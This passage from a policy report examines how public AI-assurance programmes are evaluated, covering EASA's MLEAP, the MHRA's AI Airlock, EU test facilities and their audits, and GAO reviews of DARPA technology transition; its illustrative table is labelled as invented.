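Contractors can also influence a rule through what they leave out. EASA's concept of robustness covers inputs altered by an attacker, but the executive summary does not list red teaming among the methods it compares. If EASA drew its means of compliance only from that list, a manufacturer might never have to test its model against an attacker who had studied the model.

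The main reply to the objection is that public consultation lets competitors, researchers and pilots point out biased or missing requirements. In *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* (2026), for example, the trade publisher Halldale urged aviation training organisations to comment before the deadline. But consultation favours organisations with the time and specialists to respond to a long technical document, and passengers are unlikely to comment on how a manufacturer should test a neural network. EASA's plan also provided for only a "light" impact assessment.

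Outsiders also need to be able to check the research. MLEAP used public data where it could, partly so that others could compare results. Outsiders can repeat its experiments on public speech recordings, but not those that depend on Airbus's private collection. EASA could pay a second team, with no product to sell, to repeat the most important experiments before it puts a method into its means of compliance. At a tenth of MLEAP's budget, this would cost about €146,000.

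### The AI Airlock: products first, guidance later

Regulators in other critical sectors also use outside research. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report on AI technology and existing regulation, is on the website of the UK's nuclear regulator. The MHRA, which regulates medicines and medical devices in the UK, instead uses its AI Airlock to work with companies on particular products and find out where its requirements are difficult to apply.

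The MHRA, the UK's medical device regulator, launched its AI Airlock scheme in 2024 and chose five products for the pilot that December. One predicts which patients with chronic lung disease are likely to get worse. Another, from Philips, drafts part of a radiology report, and a third answers clinicians' questions from official guidelines. A fourth monitors AI tools in hospitals and comes from Newton's Tree, which also leads one of the UK's systemic safety projects. In 2025, the UK government's Regulatory Innovation Office provided £1 million for a second phase.

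A real product can reveal a problem that a general research project would miss. For example, the software that drafts radiology reports might describe a growth correctly but leave out its size. The regulator would then have to decide whether that counts as an error, how often it may happen, and whether a radiologist is likely to notice. MLEAP's aviation cases raised similar questions, but EASA had chosen them to evaluate methods, not to help particular companies bring a product to market.

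Here, too, the regulator risks adopting what its partners can supply. If one company's product reveals a gap in the guidance, that company's solution may be the only one the regulator has seen. The MHRA can reduce this risk by comparing several products with the same problem, but the five in the pilot do very different jobs. Other manufacturers can benefit from the pilot's lessons only if the MHRA publishes them in enough detail or uses them to revise its guidance.

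## What auditors and official evaluations found

A regulator that runs a trial scheme and the companies that take part in it have reasons to call it a success. Most other programmes have the same problem. For example, TrojAI's managers and research teams wrote the final report on the programme's impact. Public auditors have less at stake, so their findings are a useful check on funders' claims.

### What an evaluation needs

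To show that a programme worked, an evaluator needs four things:

- a baseline, which is a measurement taken before the programme starts
- an outcome measure, which records the change the programme was meant to bring about
- a comparison with what would have happened without the programme, which economists need to judge additionality
- a check some years after the funding ends, to find out whether people still use the method and whether it still works.

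**Example – 100 companies served (invented figures)**

A public laboratory offers cheap robustness tests to companies whose software looks for tumours in scans. It accepts 100 companies and turns away 100 similar applicants. An independent hospital tests all 200 products on scans the developers have never seen, at the start and again two years later.

| Tumours missed per 1,000 | At the start | Two years later | Improvement |
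|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with a place | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Companies without a place | 80 | 56 | 24 |

The programme contributed about six of the improvement of 30, since software was getting better anyway. Without the second group for comparison, the laboratory could claim the full 30. Three years after the subsidy ends, 12 of the 100 companies still pay for the test.

A count of customers can show that a laboratory has failed, since one with no customers has helped nobody, but it cannot show that the laboratory has succeeded. The number of companies served would be 100 even if the tests had made no difference. Counts of papers and tools have the same weakness. GARD's researchers released Armory as planned, but few people seem to download it.

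### The European Court of Auditors on the EU's AI plans

*EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024) examined how the European Commission had carried out the EU's AI plans of 2018 and 2021. It was the first audit of the subject by the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor. The auditors reviewed documents and spending data, interviewed officials and surveyed the 27 national authorities that coordinate AI policy, 20 of which replied. They also studied ten completed AI projects in environment, transport and industrial robotics, and visited the organisations behind four of them.

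A sample of ten can reveal a gap in the Commission's procedures, but it is too small to estimate precisely how common a problem is. Only five of the ten grant agreements let the EU object if the owner wanted to transfer the results to a company outside Europe. Even if the auditors had chosen the ten at random, the true share of all projects with this safeguard could be between about 19% and 81%, at 95% confidence.

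The plans set targets for public and private investment in AI of €20 billion in total for 2018 to 2020, then €20 billion a year over the next decade. They set none for what the investment should achieve, so meeting the spending targets would not show whether the money had produced useful test methods. The Commission did not document its reasons for choosing these amounts or specify how to measure them.

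The auditors had difficulty identifying the AI projects. The Commission had not consistently labelled AI research before 2021, so the auditors searched project titles for terms such as "machine learning". This method would miss a project with a title like "Safer perception for trains". The EU had also paid for three separate classifications of AI without coordinating them.

The auditors found that AI grants produced fewer patent applications per euro than the EU's research grants as a whole, and took this as a sign that more of the research should be commercially useful. But patents are a poor measure for assurance methods. A robustness test released under an open licence might never lead to a patent, and patenting it could discourage others from adopting it.

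### Late test facilities

The 2018 plan envisaged €1.5 billion of EU money for AI test facilities. By the time of the audit, the Commission had committed €110.8 million, about 7% of that, to four facilities for health, manufacturing, farming and cities. It had not invited proposals for facilities in finance, transport, security or Earth monitoring, although the cities facility covers some transport.

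The four projects started in 2023 but could not serve customers immediately, because building their platforms would take more than a year. The manufacturing facility, for example, has five years of funding but planned to be fully operational for only three.

The European Court of Auditors attributed the delays partly to the late adoption of Digital Europe, the EU programme that funds the facilities. It also found that the facilities had no common online catalogue and no body to coordinate them with the EU's other services for companies. The planned US research resource for AI, by comparison, was to have a single website and one agency in charge.

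The auditors adopted their report in April 2024, little more than a year after the facilities started. They found that the facilities were late, but it was too soon to judge whether testing had made any product safer.

### What happened after projects ended

The auditors' most important finding for durability was that the Commission had not checked whether grant holders in the ten completed projects carried out their plans for using the results after the projects ended. It had checked the plans only while the work was under way. It also had no systematic information on which projects had succeeded, because the grant agreements did not require any.

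One project developed cybersecurity for autonomous cars from 2019 to 2022. The Commission's call had asked for technology close to practical use. The team's plan for using the results grew from about eight pages in the proposal to 47 midway through and 117 at the end. The project led to no commercial product, and the Commission had no evidence that anyone had continued the work.

Another project shows why evaluators must decide in advance what counts as success. A German company used an EU grant to improve software that helps programs run well on complex computer hardware. A US company bought the firm in 2021, and the firm then asked to transfer its intellectual property to the new owner. The responsible EU agency did not object, but the auditors found that it had not fully assessed the effect on the European economy. The sale may have been a loss for European industry, but the new owner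 has a good reason to maintain the software it paid for.

The rules have since improved under Horizon Europe, the research programme that began in 2021. Grant holders must now update their plans after a project ends, and the Commission intends to collect data on what they did. These changes should apply to the SecureAI projects.

The auditors recommended that by the end of 2025 the Commission set measurable targets for AI funding and strengthen its support for using research results, for example by monitoring projects after they end. They also wanted companies to have a single access point for the test facilities and related services by mid-2026. The Commission has since launched an online platform that connects developers with testing services and could become this access point.

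### The Commission's evaluation of Digital Europe

EU law required an evaluation of Digital Europe within four years of its start. In December 2025, the European Commission published a detailed staff document, *Interim Evaluation of the Digital Europe Programme*, and a shorter report, *The Digital Europe Programme*. Both cover the period to the end of 2024.

According to Technopolis Group's *Interim evaluation of Digital Europe Programme* (2026), the European Commission's digital department conducted the programme's interim evaluation, with a supporting study from the consultancy. The evaluation was not an independent audit, and the department also manages some of the EU's AI funding. The study included more than 100 interviews, five surveys with 1,756 participants, six focus groups, three case studies and a cost-benefit analysis.

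According to the staff document, this evidence is limited because most of the economic effects will take years to appear. Detailed information on the companies and public bodies that use the services is also scarce, partly because of data protection rules and partly because grant holders had no formal duty to track their users.

The Commission sets the baseline at zero for most of the new services. This is correct for customer numbers, since nobody could use a facility that did not exist, but it may overstate what the facilities added. LNE, the French laboratory, was working on AI certification before the health facility opened, so some customers might have bought a similar service anyway.

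The Commission also uses Europe-wide figures as a baseline, such as the share of businesses using AI, which rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 13.5% in 2024. Generative AI became widely available during the same period, so the increase provides almost no evidence about Digital Europe's effect.

The European Commission gives three main measures for the four test facilities.

| Measure | Position at the end of 2024 | Target |
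|---|---|---|
| Money invested jointly by the EU and its partners | €189.7 million | €180 million by 2027 |
| Users supported | 311, including 53 small and medium-sized companies | 1,600 by 2030, shared with two other kinds of service |
| Cases in which an organisation decides to adopt AI | No data yet | 100 by 2030 |

The facilities met the investment target three years early, but that target measures only what governments and their partners put in. The number of users is more informative. Of these, 53 (17%) were smaller companies, which is surprisingly low for facilities aimed at them. The health facility later reported that smaller companies made up 95% of the customers whose size it knew. The two sources may define a user differently.

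The staff document marks the adoption measure as on track even though there is no data for that measure, perhaps because no interim target was due by the end of 2024.

The number of organisations adopting AI is also a poor measure of success for an assurance programme. If a laboratory found that a diagnostic tool missed a third of tumours in scans from older machines, and a hospital then decided not to buy it, the test would have served its purpose without adding to that number, whereas approving the tool would have helped to meet the target. A better measure would count the serious faults that tests find and how many of them developers correct.

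The Commission acknowledges that it has no systematic data on how users of the test facilities benefited. Its staff document gives one example, LNE's review of the cancer-imaging company Median, which is taken from the health facility's own success story. That review covered only the development process and did not measure whether the product improved.

### Where the evaluation relies on users' own reports

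In its shorter report, the European Commission concludes that new infrastructure, including AI test facilities, now allows organisations to innovate faster, cut costs and depend less on suppliers outside the EU. The figures it cites come from surveys of grant holders and of companies that used the European Digital Innovation Hubs, a separate network that helps organisations adopt digital technology.

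| Reported effect | Users of the hubs | Grant holders |
|---|---|---|
| Faster growth in innovation and productivity | 56% | 52% |
| Lower costs | 39.1% | 48.1% |
| Less dependence on suppliers outside the EU | 16% | 41.7% |

These figures may be accurate for the hubs, but they are not evidence about the test facilities. Grant holders also have a reason to answer favourably, since many will want to apply for money again. A company can usually tell whether its costs have fallen, but not easily how much they would have fallen without the programme.

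The Commission also measured the digital maturity of the hubs' customers before and after they received help, and 90% improved. This is better evidence than a single survey, but the companies assessed their own maturity with an online tool, and there was no comparison group. Companies that ask for help with digital technology probably intend to invest in it anyway.

The shorter report's figure of more than 54,600 companies served by the hubs should also be treated with caution. According to a footnote in the staff document, about 38,700 of these are an estimate of organisations that attended networking events. The hubs had registered about 16,800 organisations as customers, including 1,727 public bodies.

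The user surveys' questions on additionality did cover the test facilities, but the Commission combines the answers with those of people who used supercomputers, training and the hubs. Across all these groups, about 61% agreed that the services were cheaper than the alternatives, and 54% that they were unique in the EU. Subsidised services would be expected to seem cheaper, and the answers do not show how many users would have bought a test at full price.

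The programme's co-funding is not a good guide to this either. Digital Europe grants signed by the end of 2024 totalled €1.75 billion, for projects costing €3.17 billion. Companies covered only 27% of the remaining €1.41 billion, and some of them received national or regional subsidies towards their share.

The staff document also discusses what happens after the funding ends. The European Commission owns the digital services it buys through public contracts and has to keep them in use, but it accepts that it has no comprehensive strategy for doing so. This warning does not cover the test facilities, which run on grants and whose operators must find their own income.

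### DARPA's record up to 2018

The American evidence is older and is not specific to AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has examined several times whether military research reaches its intended users, a process the Pentagon calls technology transition.

GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) reviewed DARPA programmes that finished between 2010 and 2014. It found that DARPA had had some success, but GAO could not reliably report how often the 150 completed programmes led to a transition, because DARPA defined and assessed transition inconsistently. Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015) describes a programme labelled "follow-on development", which GAO counted as a failure to transition because its funding had stopped.

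The auditors also examined a random sample of ten programmes to find out what helped. The most important factors were demand from the armed forces or industry and a link to a subject of lasting interest to DARPA. Both were usually visible when a programme began, so a funder could look for them before spending money.

DARPA treated transition as less important than inventing new technology. It left the task largely to programme managers, who received little training in it, and its regular reviews did not consistently examine their plans. GAO made three recommendations:

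- assess transition plans at the existing reviews
- give programme managers more training in transition
- publish more technical data from completed programmes.

The Pentagon replied that DARPA's director already discussed transition with managers throughout a programme, that training suited to each programme worked better, and that DARPA should not have to use particular public databases. DARPA said in 2018 that it planned no further action, and GAO closed all three recommendations as not implemented.

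GARD began the following year. Publishing its tools came close to what GAO had wanted. The later handover of the tools to the Pentagon's AI office could count as a successful transition under the usual definition, even if nobody there uses them.

GAO had already identified this gap in 2013, when it found that most of the Pentagon programmes it reviewed for helping new technology reach military users did not track projects after handing them over. The programmes had limited knowledge of whether the technology saved money or went into a product. About a quarter of the projects had gone to other organisations, such as test centres, for further development, so a handover did not always mean the technology was ready to use.

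Setting aside money for a tool is much stronger evidence of demand than accepting a copy. Officials estimated that military users had committed future funding to 88 of the 175 projects that a Pentagon scheme for rapid innovation began paying for in 2011. When GAO checked 44 completed projects in 2015, half had reached a military user. But the scheme had no overall target to compare this with, and no effective way of tracking what happened to its projects.

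### How to test the test facilities

The EU could still find out whether TEF-Health, its health facility, improves the products it tests. The facility already scores every eligible application, so evaluators could compare companies that received a service with companies that had similar scores but did not receive one. The comparison would be imperfect because the laboratories choose their customers and may prefer the companies most likely to succeed. When suitable applicants outnumber places, the facility could draw lots among those with similar scores, much as the UK's AI Security Institute considered doing for its grants.

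An independent hospital could then test the products on hidden scans before the service and again two years later. At LNE's top price of €6,000 for a robustness evaluation, testing 200 products twice would cost €2.4 million, or 4% of the health facility's €60 million budget. If 40 of the 100 products without the service failed the final test, compared with 20 of the 100 with it, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. LNE should not run these tests itself, because it would be judging the value of its own services.

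The last step would be much cheaper. In 2030, more than two years after the grant is due to end, someone could ask each company whether it had bought another robustness test at full price, and ask the notified bodies whether they had relied on the results.
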